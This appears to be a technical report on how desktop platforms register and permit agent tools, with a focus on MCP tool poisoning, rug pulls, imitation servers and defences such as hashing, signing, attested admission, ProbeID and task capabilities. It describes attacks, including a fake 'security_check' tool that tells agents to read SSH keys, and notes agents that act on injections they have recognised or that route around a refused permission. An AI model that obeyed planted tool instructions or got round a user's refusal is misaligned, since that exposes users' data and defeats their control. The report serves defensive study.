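With the second setting, a user could let an agent control Mail but not Messages, to take an example quoted by Hackett (2026) in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*. The user can also make an app ask each time it needs access, and the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another. On 4 December, Pandey (2026) reported in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that another feature, Private Folders, lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk.

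These changes apply only to new requests. An agent that already has full access keeps it until the user revokes it, and people who adopted agents early are the most likely to have granted it. Some testers have complained that the menu bar reminder annoys them when it appears for apps they approved long ago, such as window managers. If harmless utilities trigger the reminder all day, users may stop noticing it when an agent triggers it.

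The new prompts also don't apply to Apple's own assistant, Siri AI. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, has some sympathy for the complaint that Siri AI has access to user data comparable to its competitors' without facing the prompts or appearing in the Full Disk Access list. Viticci still prefers the new system because experienced users can grant full access as before and others can limit an agent to certain folders. Exempting Siri AI doesn't require Mac users to trust another company. But Siri AI can be the target of a prompt injection like any other agent, and users can't check or withdraw its access in that list.

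macOS 27 may also protect some hosts' configuration files. Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, quotes a user who found that the system now keeps other programs out of the data folders of certain apps, including Firefox. Claude Desktop stores its MCP configuration in a folder of the same type. If Apple's selection covers it, another program could no longer add a server there unnoticed, but it is unclear whether the selection includes any MCP host.

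### D-Bus and portals on Linux

Most Linux desktops use D-Bus, a system that passes messages between programs. A program takes a name on the user's session bus, such as `org.freedesktop.portal.Desktop`, and offers methods that other programs can call. Any program on the bus can list the names in use and the names of services that the bus can start on demand. It can then use D-Bus introspection to get the name and argument types of each method a service offers. The result resembles a `tools/list` response, but it normally lacks the plain-language descriptions that a model uses to determine when to use a tool. A developer could write an MCP server that adds these descriptions and translates an agent's calls into D-Bus messages.

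D-Bus does little to verify who provides a service. A program running as the user can normally claim any unused name on the session bus, or place a file in the home folder that tells the bus which command to run for a name. The service also runs separately from its caller. Flatpak's *System Integration* notes that services started by the bus get their environment variables from the session's manager, not from the desktop or a command line. Limits on the caller don't automatically apply to the service. A sandboxed agent that could call every service on the bus might therefore ask one outside the sandbox to open a file for it, another case of the confused deputy problem.

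Flatpak, which distributes sandboxed Linux apps, deals with this by filtering the apps' access to the bus. The default filter still lets them call desktop portals, according to Flatpak's *Portal API Reference*. Portals are D-Bus services that give apps access to files, screenshots and other features under permissions that the user controls. A program called `xdg-desktop-portal` forwards an app's request to a component for the user's desktop environment, according to ArchWiki's *XDG Desktop Portal*. That component can show a dialog. For the sorting job, a sandboxed assistant would open the file chooser, and the user would grant access by selecting the Downloads folder.

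Portals protect files only from programs that have no other way to reach them. Flatpak's *For App Developers* says that unsandboxed apps may use the same dialogs, but these apps can also open the user's files directly. A coding agent installed from npm and started in a terminal normally runs without a sandbox, so it doesn't need a portal.

No Linux distribution or desktop project seems to have released a shared registry of agent tools. The nearest proposal is older and unrelated to AI. *Intent-based sharing support in dbus* (Opper, 2024) suggested a D-Bus interface with two methods for sharing content between apps, and included a small demonstration. A practical obstacle to a registry is that the many groups that maintain Linux distributions and desktops would have to agree on one format. Linux users can still restrict agents without a registry, for example with Microsoft Execution Containers.

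### How the platforms compare

Windows is the only one of these systems with a built-in list of MCP servers meant for agents from any company. Apple's list is closer to a finished product, but it mainly serves Apple's own assistant. The systems also differ in what a running tool can access. Windows runs contained servers under a separate agent account, so a faulty server starts with less than the user's full access. An app intent has the same access as the app that offers it, while a server from a configuration file usually has the user's access, subject to TCC on a Mac.

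| System | Who may register a tool | Who may list tools | What checks permission | Where the tool runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Anyone who can edit the file | The host, and any program that can read the file | The host, if its maker built a prompt; TCC on a Mac | On the computer as the user, or on a remote server |
| macOS App Intents | The developer of an installed app | Siri AI and other Apple features | Siri AI's rules on context, the app's own checks, and TCC | In the app or its extension |
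| Linux D-Bus | Any program running as the user | Any program on the session bus, unless a sandbox filters its access | The service itself, or a portal for sandboxed apps | In the service's own process, usually as the user |
| Windows on-device registry | An app package when the user installs it, or someone using `odr.exe` | Programs on the PC, after Windows filters the results | The registry and the MCP proxy | In a separate session under an agent account, or on a remote server |

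## False, copied and changing tool descriptions

A tool's description is both documentation and part of the text the model acts on, whichever system lists the tool. Instructions in one tool's description can therefore change how an agent uses another tool.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a malicious tool named `security_check`. According to its description, the agent must read the user's private SSH key, a file that can be used to log in to other computers, before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the agent first reads the key with an ordinary file tool. It never calls `security_check`, so a host that asks for approval before a new tool runs would not show a prompt for it. The user has probably already approved the file tool that reads the key.

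MCP doesn't restrict the content or length of tool descriptions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) inspected the code of 11 agent frameworks, software libraries for building agents, and found that all 11 pass descriptions to the model unchecked. Tool results and the text that explains each input reach the model in the same way.

### Four problems

Tool poisoning means placing misleading instructions in a tool's description or output, as in `security_check`. In the sorting job, an attacker might write in a tool's description that every file the agent moves also needs a "backup copy" in a shared folder.

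A tool can also imitate one that people trust. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that the Python package library PyPI had two unofficial Slack servers, `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`, when Slack had no official one. Users could not tell from the install command that these were unofficial. Names can also clash inside a host. If two servers both offer `move_file`, the host needs a rule for which one receives the call, and a bad rule sends the user's files to the wrong server.

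Some descriptions contain no harmful instruction and simply promote the tool. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested a sentence that called a tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and urged the model to use it at every opportunity. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool with this sentence in its description more than seven times as often as an identical tool without it.

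Finally, a tool can change after the user has approved it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. For example, a user might approve a server that saves notes on the PC. A month later, its developer could add a line to the tool's description telling agents to include the user's recent emails in each note. The developer could also leave the description alone and change the code to upload every note.

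### How often poisoning works

Wang and colleagues made the first large measurement of tool poisoning. They took 45 real servers with 353 tools and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned tool whose description hid an instruction. The model's prompt listed the poisoned tool beside the server's genuine ones. An attack succeeded if the model wrote a call to a genuine tool that would carry out the hidden instruction. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models that resisted had mostly ignored the instruction rather than refusing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%.

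Attacks that changed one value in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that needed an extra, unrelated call succeeded 36.7% of the time if the user's request matched the poisoned tool's supposed purpose and 26.7% if it didn't. A changed value is also harder for a person to notice than an extra call. In the sorting job, the agent would call `move_file` as expected, but with a different destination.

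The wording of an attack also affected whether it worked. Wang and colleagues copied attacks from InjecAgent, an older test that hides instructions in tool results, into tool descriptions, and almost none worked. Their own attacks included a condition for acting, the action itself, and a plausible reason for it. They suggest that without a condition, nothing prompts the model to follow an instruction in a long list of tools.

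Their results also suggested that more capable models were easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Attacks on the smallest Qwen3 model tested succeeded 14.0% of the time with reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on. Newer results don't support this as a general rule.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models on 22–24 July 2026, using the 11 frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's programming interface. In each run, they connected an agent to a malicious server and to a legitimate server with five file and web tools. They placed a secret in the agent's folder and ran a web server to record any data sent to it. Their 45 attack scenarios succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9%.

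The secret reached the researchers' web server in 255 runs, under 3% of the total. That figure probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 of the other successful attacks the model put the attacker's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. The tool in this test was a stand-in that sent nothing, but a real attacker's tool could have sent the data.

The choice of model affected the attack success rate most. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% against GPT-5.5 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. The figure for Fable 5 excludes runs in which the provider's filter blocked the request before the model answered. Counting all of those as successful attacks would raise it to 13.5%. Newer models weren't always safer. Attacks succeeded 43.7% of the time against Mistral Large 3, compared with 21.6% against Mistral Large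 2. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but still made the call.

Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence in any of them. The AG2 configuration had a rate of only 4.6% because it seldom completed the calls the attacks needed.

A model's score in one test doesn't reliably predict its score in another. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox and 3.6% in the 2026 test, which used different attacks and scoring and perhaps a different version of the model. Neither test used the Windows registry, and both assumed that the malicious server was already connected. The percentages therefore don't estimate how likely an attack is on a particular PC, which also depends on how often people install malicious servers.

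### How wording wins the agent's choice

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) automated the kind of praise described above. They chose ten tasks, such as weather forecasting, with five suitable tools and 100 user requests for each. An attacking model rewrote one tool's name and description, then revised them based on how often the agent chose the tool, usually for ten rounds. The attacker couldn't change the tool's inputs. The researchers also tried adding fixed text to the description, including the sentence about the most effective function and claims that OpenAI and over 100,000 users trusted the tool.

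As a defence, they had the agent's own model rewrite every description in neutral language before choosing a tool. The table shows how often each agent chose the promoted tool, in percent. An even split among five tools would be 20%.

| Agent's model | Original text | ToolTweak | Fixed addition | ToolTweak, neutral rewrite | Fixed addition, neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 30.2 |
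| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 37.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 | 32.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 | 30.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 27.2 | 20.4 |

The fixed addition was more effective than the automated attack on five of the six models, so an attacker doesn't need much skill. Neutral rewriting removed most of the addition's effect but worked less well against ToolTweak, perhaps partly because the rewriting left the tool's name unchanged. In a separate test, Sneh and colleagues found that models chose very unevenly between two tools that were identical except that one name ended in "1" and the other in "2".

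*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older and newer models on tools that web pages offer to agents. In most conditions that relied on wording, the newer models chose the malicious tool less often on average, but results varied by model. In one condition, the rate rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 78% for GPT-5.4 but fell from 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% for Claude Opus 4.6.

When an honest developer words a tool's description to make agents choose it, the result is close to advertising. The wording becomes a security problem when the chosen tool misuses the data it receives. For example, a file-search tool that receives most of an agent's requests can collect information about what the user is looking for, even if its description contains no malicious instructions for a scanner to detect.

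### Signatures, fixed lists and hashes

A publisher signs a package by using a secret key to compute a value from its contents, which anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly these contents, and on Windows a certificate ties the key to a publisher's name. Package identity lets the system distinguish two servers that are both named "Slack". This helps against imitation only if the host or the user checks the identity, because the model receives only the tools' names and descriptions.

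Other registries have weaker checks. According to Errico and colleagues, publishers can join the public MCP registry by proving they control a GitHub repository or a web domain. The registry requires no code review or malware scan, and the researchers worry that people will mistake a listing for approval.

Hosts need a separate check for tools with the same name. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in the 2026 test, refuses to load two such tools. This blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate name and reduced the framework's overall attack rate to 16.6%. The rule wouldn't stop an attacker from using `move_files` instead of `move_file`. A malicious server could also presumably copy a name to stop the legitimate tool from loading. Adding the server's identity to each tool's name would avoid the clash, so both tools could load.

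A fixed tool list, such as `static_responses` on Windows, can show that a server still offers what its publisher declared, but not that the declaration was honest. A host can make a similar check without the publisher's help by using hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different value. Shaikh and Montaruli describe the procedure:

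1. The first time a server lists its tools, the host stores a hash of each description and input schema.
2. Each later time, it computes the hashes again.
3. If one differs, it warns the user or refuses the tool.

Matching hashes prove that a tool's description is the same as when the host first saw it. This check also works for remote servers and for servers from a configuration file, which have no declared list to compare. None of the frameworks performs it. The check can't detect a description that was poisoned from the start, or a change in the code behind an unchanged description. Legitimate updates also trigger warnings, which users may learn to dismiss.

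Scanning descriptions for suspicious text could catch some poisoned ones when a tool first appears. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they recommended another tool from the same server. The attacks it missed included instructions in languages other than English. Those that combined Chinese or German text with a claim about compliance were among the most effective, succeeding 66.0% of the time.

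### Attested admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a check before a host uses a remote server. TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses, shows that the host has reached the named address, and OAuth, a login standard, shows that the user may use the service. Neither shows that the user's organisation has approved the server as a source of tools.

Under the proposal, the server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address. The document states the server's identity and the level of sensitive data it may handle. The host then works through these checks and rejects the server if one fails:

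1. The document is valid, describes an MCP server and has a signature.
2. The signing key is on the host's list of trusted keys, has not expired, and may vouch for the stated level.
3. The signature matches the document's contents.
4. The stated level is high enough for the task.
5. If the document names particular web hosts, the server is on one of them.

Passing proves that a signer the organisation trusts has vouched for this server at this level, but it doesn't approve every tool. The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and blocks any other call before it reaches the network. In Metere's example, an agent is allowed to search a Gmail account and draft messages, but a hidden instruction to delete all the mail would fail because the list has no delete tool. A list like this would be useful for remote servers in the Windows registry, whose entries don't declare any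 tools.

Metere, whose company Enclawed makes the software, tested it with a language model that invented tool names and forged documents. The software blocked all 27,025 distinct names and rejected all 14,378 forgeries. A few well-chosen cases would have shown nearly as much, because the software compares names exactly and the attacking model had no secret key. A smaller set of hand-designed tests was more useful because it exposed a flaw that let an attacker reuse a valid document from a different web host. The fifth check now prevents this.

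The tests don't cover a properly approved server that misuses its permitted tools, which Metere puts outside the scheme. Detecting changes to a tool after approval would also require a separate monitor. Another obstacle is that public servers don't yet publish the signed document. For Gmail, Enclawed relies on its own signed extension instead, so the approval comes from Enclawed, not Google.

### Secure MCP's registry of trusted components

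*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building identity into the protocol itself. Its Secure MCP has a trusted component registry that covers users, agents, servers, models and data sources. Applicants submit evidence, which for an agent includes a description of its functions, hashes of its code or model, and the limits on its behaviour. The registry reviews the evidence, assigns a 32-character identity code, and issues a digital credential tied to that code. Both sides of a connection present their credentials before any call, and each call carries a record of who authorised it.

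A valid credential proves that the registry has accepted the component and has not since revoked it. The registry also checks for deceptive or duplicate names and keeps a version history. If a component misbehaves or its credential leaks, the registry can lock or deactivate its identity while keeping the records for investigators.

Hou and colleagues support the design with worked examples and a table matching risks to protections, but they report no measurements of attacks against it. Some of the matches look optimistic. For instance, the table lists signed descriptions as protection against wording that manipulates an agent's choice. A signature would stop an outsider from adding such wording, but the attacker in the ToolTweak experiment was the tool's own provider, who could sign the persuasive version. The design also depends on a reviewer who is willing and able to examine every component,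 and on separate organisations accepting that reviewer's decisions.

### ProbeID: checking what a tool does

The checks so far examine text, keys and records, whereas *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a tool still behaves as it did when someone first approved it. At approval, ProbeID sends the tool a set of valid inputs, called probes, and stores the responses. Before a later use, it secretly picks some of the probes and sends them to every tool that might be the right one. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and scores how much each response differs from the stored one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. It averages the scores for each tool and picks the tool with the lowest average. If even that tool differs too much from the stored responses, or two tools are almost equally close, it makes no choice.

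The number of probes needed depends mostly on how different the wrong tools are. Let γ be the smallest gap between a wrong tool's expected score and the genuine tool's, N the number of candidates, and δ the acceptable chance of error. If the genuine tool is among the candidates and the probes are random and independent, ProbeID picks correctly with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of probes m satisfies

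m > (2/γ²) × ln(2N/δ).

With ten candidates, a gap of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, this gives 48 probes. Doubling the candidates to 20 raises the number only to 54, but shrinking the gap to 0.1 raises it to about 1,200. An attacker therefore gains little by adding many crude imitations, but a single imitation that differs only on rare inputs is hard to catch.

In a test with recorded tool responses, ProbeID had to pick out a genuine tool from eight imitations with the same description. It succeeded in 95.6% of cases. Methods that read only descriptions did about as well as chance (one in nine). ProbeID's errors came from imitations that gave the same responses as the genuine tool on every probe.

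Chen and colleagues also tested replacing genuine tools with changed ones. For eight tools whose changes the stored probes could reveal, a version that looks for exact matches wrongly accepted the replacement 15.4% of the time with 8 probes, 0.6% with 32, and never with 64 or more. It didn't reject any genuine tool. For two other tools, none of the stored probes could reveal the change, so the replacements always passed.

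Those two tools limited ProbeID's benefit in a test with a working agent. Altered tools gave the agent wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. All the wrong values in those 9 tasks came from the two tools. The benchmark scored every task as a success in both cases, so a user who checked only whether the agent had finished would not have noticed the problem.

The main drawback is the number of extra calls. One check in the agent test used up to 512 calls to a tool, which can take minutes if the tool is slow and remote. The probes also run the tool, so testing `move_file` requires a disposable folder to avoid rearranging the user's documents. A host could safely test `search_files`, but it would need a fixed test folder because the results would otherwise change with the user's files.

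Legitimate changes also create work, because someone has to approve a new set of stored responses after each one. Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 real servers over 11 weeks and found that the responses of seven changed, although the version numbers were fixed. They found no evidence of malice. Three were weather tools with updated content, and three others changed because reinstalling them brought in a different version of a supporting library.

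ProbeID also can't detect harm that leaves the responses unchanged. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every message to attackers. If such a server returned the normal confirmation each time, it would pass every probe.

### Removal and blame

The main objection to signatures and hashes is that a malicious publisher can use both. The publisher signs a poisoned description, the host stores its hash, and every later check succeeds. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a study of where to place MCP defences, similarly argues that once a malicious component has entered a registry, later layers may run it correctly and still produce an unsafe result.

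Defenders can reply that these schemes make it possible to remove a bad tool and identify its publisher. If several users report a server, the signature connects their copies to one key. A registry can then block that key, and administrators can search other computers for the same hash. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, note that browser extension stores and the package libraries npm and PyPI began with few controls. Malicious packages later pushed them towards stronger signing, publisher checks and reputation systems.

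This reply is right, but removal only helps after someone has discovered the harm. Removing the Postmark server wouldn't recover the emails it had copied. Removal also has to reach the computers that already trust the publisher. Metere's scheme has no online way yet to cancel a stolen key, so hosts could keep accepting the key until it expires or an administrator removes it.

Blame works best against publishers with something to lose. A company that has verified its name to get a certificate may fear exposure, while an attacker who needs only a GitHub repository can open another account. There is also little agreement about who else should stop a bad tool. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said hosts should review tool calls, while LangChain, a framework maker, said its library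 was not the place to validate descriptions. Microsoft rejected a report about its AutoGen framework because AutoGen's documentation treats MCP servers as trusted.

That assumption is hard to defend for a desktop registry that accepts servers from any publisher with a certificate. Requiring signatures for entry is still reasonable, since they make imitation harder and removal possible. But a signature doesn't justify giving the server's tools access to more of the user's files than the task needs.

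## How Windows decides which agent may use which tool

A signature helps show who published a server, but Windows still has to decide whether a particular agent may use it. The MCP proxy does this when a host connects. Microsoft has documented little of the process, so most of the detail comes from Origin's reverse engineering of the preview in March 2026. The researchers started `odr.exe` from WinDbg, Microsoft's debugger, and connected to a sample server. Windows made its checks in this order:

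1. Identify the host that started `odr.exe`.
2. If the server is remote, check whether policy allows remote servers.
3. If the caller is SYSTEM, the account that runs many Windows services, allow the connection and skip the remaining checks.
4. If the server is unpackaged and the reduced-protection policy is on, allow the connection and skip the remaining checks.
5. Check that the server's manifest contains a valid static tool list.
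6. Look up the user's consent, and prompt the user if no stored decision settles the matter.

### How Windows identifies the host

The host starts `odr.exe` and is normally its parent process, so Windows checks the parent processes to identify the connecting program. It rejects four programs from a fixed list: Command Prompt, PowerShell, Explorer and Winlogon, which handles logging on. Origin doesn't give the reason, but all four routinely start other programs, so their names would be little help in identifying the agent requesting the server.

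Windows then collects three kinds of evidence about the program it has found:

- descriptive text from the program's file, such as the product name, company name and version
- the file's signing certificate
- the package identity, if the program has one

The developer can write anything in the descriptive text, but the certificate ties the file to a publisher. Package identity also names the app. In Origin's test it was `Microsoft.WinDbg_8wekyb3d8bbwe!Microsoft.WinDbg`, which is the package family name followed by the app's name within the package. As with servers, the code after the underscore depends on the publisher's name in the certificate, so another company couldn't get the same identity by calling its own package WinDbg.

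### The policy settings

The proxy first looks for a policy set by the company that manages the PC. If it finds none, it uses a value in the Windows registry, a settings database unrelated to the tool registry.

The `DisableRemoteAgentConnectors` policy controls remote servers, which are allowed by default. Microsoft's policy reference lists three values: 0 for "User in control", 1 for "Force Enable" and 2 for "Force Disable". The values seem to describe the connectors, so 1 would turn remote servers on despite the "Disable" in the policy's name. An administrator could easily get this backwards and should test the result on one PC. Windows checks this policy before the SYSTEM exception, so a company's ban on remote servers also applies to Windows services.

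The SYSTEM exception gives SYSTEM little new access, since that account can already reach almost everything on the PC, but it means the user sees no prompt. If a service running as SYSTEM connects to a server on behalf of a less privileged program, the service must check that program's rights itself, or it becomes a confused deputy.

The reduced-protection policy is `AgentConnectorMinimumPolicy`, with the values 0 ("User in control"), 1 ("Restricted") and 2 ("Bypass"). On an unmanaged PC, the "Reduce protections for agent connectors" switch sets the equivalent value. The switch is off by default, only an administrator can change it, and it applies to everyone who uses the PC, according to Brink's *Enable or Disable Reducing Protections for Agent Connectors in Windows 11*.

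Servers in app packages ignore the bypass and go through the remaining checks. Windows has the least information about the publishers of unpackaged servers, yet Origin reports that the bypass exempts these servers from all further checks, which would include the consent check. If so, a developer who turns on the bypass to test one unpackaged bundle also lets every host on the PC use every other unpackaged bundle in the registry without a prompt.

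Companies can set these policies only on the Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions of the Windows Insider preview. Windows Pro, which many small companies use, doesn't support them.

### What Windows records when the user consents

For the last check, `odr.exe` sends the identities of the user, the host and the server to the Capability Access Manager, a Windows service that also manages apps' access to the camera and microphone. The service accepts such requests only from SYSTEM or from Windows' own AI packages, including the one that contains `odr.exe`. An ordinary program therefore can't record an approval by calling the service directly.

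The service looks up its stored decisions. If it needs a new one, another Windows component shows a dialog with the names of the host and the server. Separate dialogs cover letting a host use a server and access to files. The server's name comes from the `name` field of its manifest, which the publisher writes. Unless the dialog also shows the verified publisher, a server from an unknown company could appear under a familiar name.

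The service keeps its decisions in a database file called `CapabilityConsentStorage.db`. Origin's test produced a record with these parts:

| Part of the record | Value in the test |
|---|---|
| User | The researcher's Windows account |
| Host | WinDbg's package identity |
| Server | The sample server's package, extension and name |
| Resource | 0, meaning not applicable; the only resource defined was Files |
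| Operation | 0, meaning not applicable; the only operation defined was KnownFolders |
| Decision | 2 at first, then 0 after the user chose to allow access always |

A decision of 0 means "always allow", so the service returns without asking again. A decision of 2 makes it ask the next time. Origin interprets 2 as "allow once", though it may be the value for any pair without a lasting decision. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) describes matching choices in Settings, where users can allow an agent to use each connector always, only after asking, or never.

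It isn't clear how long "once" lasts. Origin found that Windows checks consent when a program lists the servers and when the proxy starts a connection, but doesn't describe another check before each `tools/call` message. If there is none, a single approval covers every call until the host disconnects, so one click in the sorting job would authorise several hundred file moves.

The service also stores a general decision for each host and one for each server. Origin found that an approval updates these general decisions as well as the record for the pair. It is unclear from Origin's account whether choosing "always allow" for one server could also let the host use other servers without a prompt. The separate record for each pair suggests that Microsoft didn't intend this, but only Microsoft's documentation or a test with several servers could show whether it happens.

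Only SYSTEM can open the database file, so a malicious program can't add an approval to it or read it to learn which agents the user trusts. This is a clear improvement on a host's configuration file, but an administrator could still get access by running a program as SYSTEM. On some preview builds, Windows keeps the decisions in the settings database instead, and Origin doesn't say who can change them there.

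### How the same check filters the list

Origin's debugger also recorded which functions called one another while a program listed the servers. For each server, a filter in the registry runs the same policy and consent check that the proxy runs for a connection. If a user has blocked a server for one assistant, that assistant shouldn't receive it in the list. The server's tool descriptions then never reach the assistant's model, so a poisoned description can't influence it.

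If the filter removed servers that the user hasn't yet decided about, the host couldn't find them and the user would never get a chance to approve them. The filter might therefore remove only servers that the user or a policy has refused. In that case, the host could give the model an undecided server's static tool list before the user sees any consent prompt, though a careful host would wait for consent.

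The proxy looks up the server in this filtered list when a host connects, so a host can't use a saved copy of the list to get around a later refusal.

### Several programs behind one identity

Identifying a host by its parent processes works well when each agent is a separate app, but less well when agents run inside another program. In the test with the Uno Platform server, Settings listed Terminal as the only agent. That fits Origin's findings, because Windows would skip PowerShell and reach the Terminal window containing it. If the user approves a server for one coding agent in Terminal, other agents and scripts running there probably get the same approval. A code editor with several AI extensions could have the same problem.

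The parent process is also weak evidence of identity. Windows records it mainly to show how a process started, and other programs can influence what it records. Programs running as the same user can often interfere with one another, so a valid certificate on the host's file doesn't prove that every request from its process came from the publisher's code.

Windows identifies the host through `odr.exe`, which runs as the user, works out which host started it, and passes the result to the consent service. The service verifies that the request came from `odr.exe`, but Origin's trace doesn't show it checking the host's identity independently. A stronger design would have the host connect directly to the service, so that Windows could read the host's package identity from its access token, which an ordinary program can't rewrite. But every host would then need new connection code, which `odr.exe`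 lets developers avoid.

Until Microsoft enforces its rule that hosts need a package identity, Windows has to identify an unpackaged host from its certificate and descriptive text. Many agents are scripts that run inside a general program such as Node.js. The certificate then belongs to that program's maker, so approving one script could approve every script the program runs. Microsoft's sample host is a JavaScript program that developers start with `npm run start`, so it probably has no package identity.

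Enforcing the rule would give each packaged agent its own identity. It would also exclude many existing command-line agents until their developers packaged them, which may be why Microsoft hasn't enforced it yet.

### Approvals that outlast the task

A user who chooses "always allow" during the sorting job is probably thinking only about the Downloads folder that afternoon. The record of that choice has no field for the task and, as far as Origin's description shows, no expiry date. If, six months later, the assistant reads a PDF with a hidden instruction, it can still use the File Explorer server without asking the user.

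The approval probably also survives updates, because the identities in the record contain no version number and the record has no field for a tool list. A developer could add tools in a new version of a server, update the manifest to match, and keep every user's consent. If the consent record included a hash of the tool list, Windows could detect the change and prompt the user again.

File access has a similar problem because Microsoft grants it to the host rather than to each server the host uses. Users can change their decisions in Settings, and the consent service has functions that clear every approval for a host or server, but users have to remember that the approval exists.

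*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises "always allow" choices for silently widening what the user trusts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. Windows could also offer session-long approvals by deleting them when the host closes.

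### Prompts that users learn to accept

Shorter approvals mean more prompts. In a 2025 interview with The Verge, reprinted by BusinessGhana as *Windows is getting support for the USB C of AI apps*, Microsoft's David Weston expected that attacks would run without any human involvement if Windows never prompted users. He also expected that too many prompts would repeat the problems of User Account Control, which annoyed users with requests for administrator approval and which Apple mocked in advertisements.

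*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. The study counted only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often prompts prevented harm.

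Even a prompt that describes an action accurately can omit information the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that this information may lie outside the action itself. A prompt to move `invoice.pdf` into a folder called `Projects` looks harmless, but the user may not remember that the folder synchronises with a client's computer.

Frequent approval doesn't prove trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people may keep approving because they are tired or need to finish their work. If Windows offered "always allow" to users who had approved a server several times, some might grant it permanent permission out of fatigue.

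Most of this evidence comes from coding agents that ask about individual commands. Windows asks once for each combination of host and server, so most users should see far fewer prompts. But the prompt appears before the user has seen the agent do anything, and the user has to decide about all 11 File Explorer tools from just the names of the host and the server.

### Approving a server, a tool or a task

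In May 2025, Microsoft said that users would have to approve each pair of client and tool, with separate permissions for individual resources. In the preview that Origin examined, users instead approve a host and a whole server. Microsoft may have postponed the finer permissions, or may have used "tool" loosely to mean a server. The consent record already has fields for a resource and an operation, so Microsoft could probably add finer permissions without replacing the database.

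Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose a more detailed scheme based on capabilities. A capability is a grant of authority for particular actions within stated limits. Their design has a registry that stores each tool's inputs, side effects and required capabilities, and a policy component that checks every call. For the sorting job, a capability might contain these limits:

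- **Tools:** `search_files`, `create_directory` and `move_file`
- **Resource:** the Downloads folder
- **Arguments:** both the source and the destination of a move must be inside that folder
- **Time:** one hour
- **Human approval:** required before a move replaces an existing file

The system blocks any call outside these limits, and the user can cancel the capability early. The model can generate a call, but ordinary code with fixed rules determines whether it runs. Even if the model followed a hidden instruction to copy the tax folder, the call would fail because the folder is outside Downloads.

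The table compares this with simpler approvals for a folder of 300 files. It leaves out the separate prompt for file access.

| What the user approves | Prompts | What a misled agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The whole server | 1 | Use any of the 11 tools on any file it can reach |
| Each tool | 3 | Move any file it can reach to another folder it can reach |
| Each call | More than 300 | Anything the user approves out of habit |
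| A capability for the task | 1, plus any replacements | Misplace or rename files inside Downloads |

Approving each tool separately protects less than it appears to because tools overlap. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a user refuses permission. If a user refuses `move_file` for a text document, an agent could read the document and create a copy with a different tool. The capability avoids much of this problem because its folder limit applies to all the tools, but it can't prevent harm that arises from a series of permitted calls. Sharma and Shah acknowledge this and suggest checking an agent's action history, but note that such checks may depend on classifiers that make mistakes.

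### What finer control costs

Approving every call would take a long time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who approved each action spent about eight seconds per action. At that rate, approving 300 file moves would take about 40 minutes, longer than many people would need to sort the files themselves.

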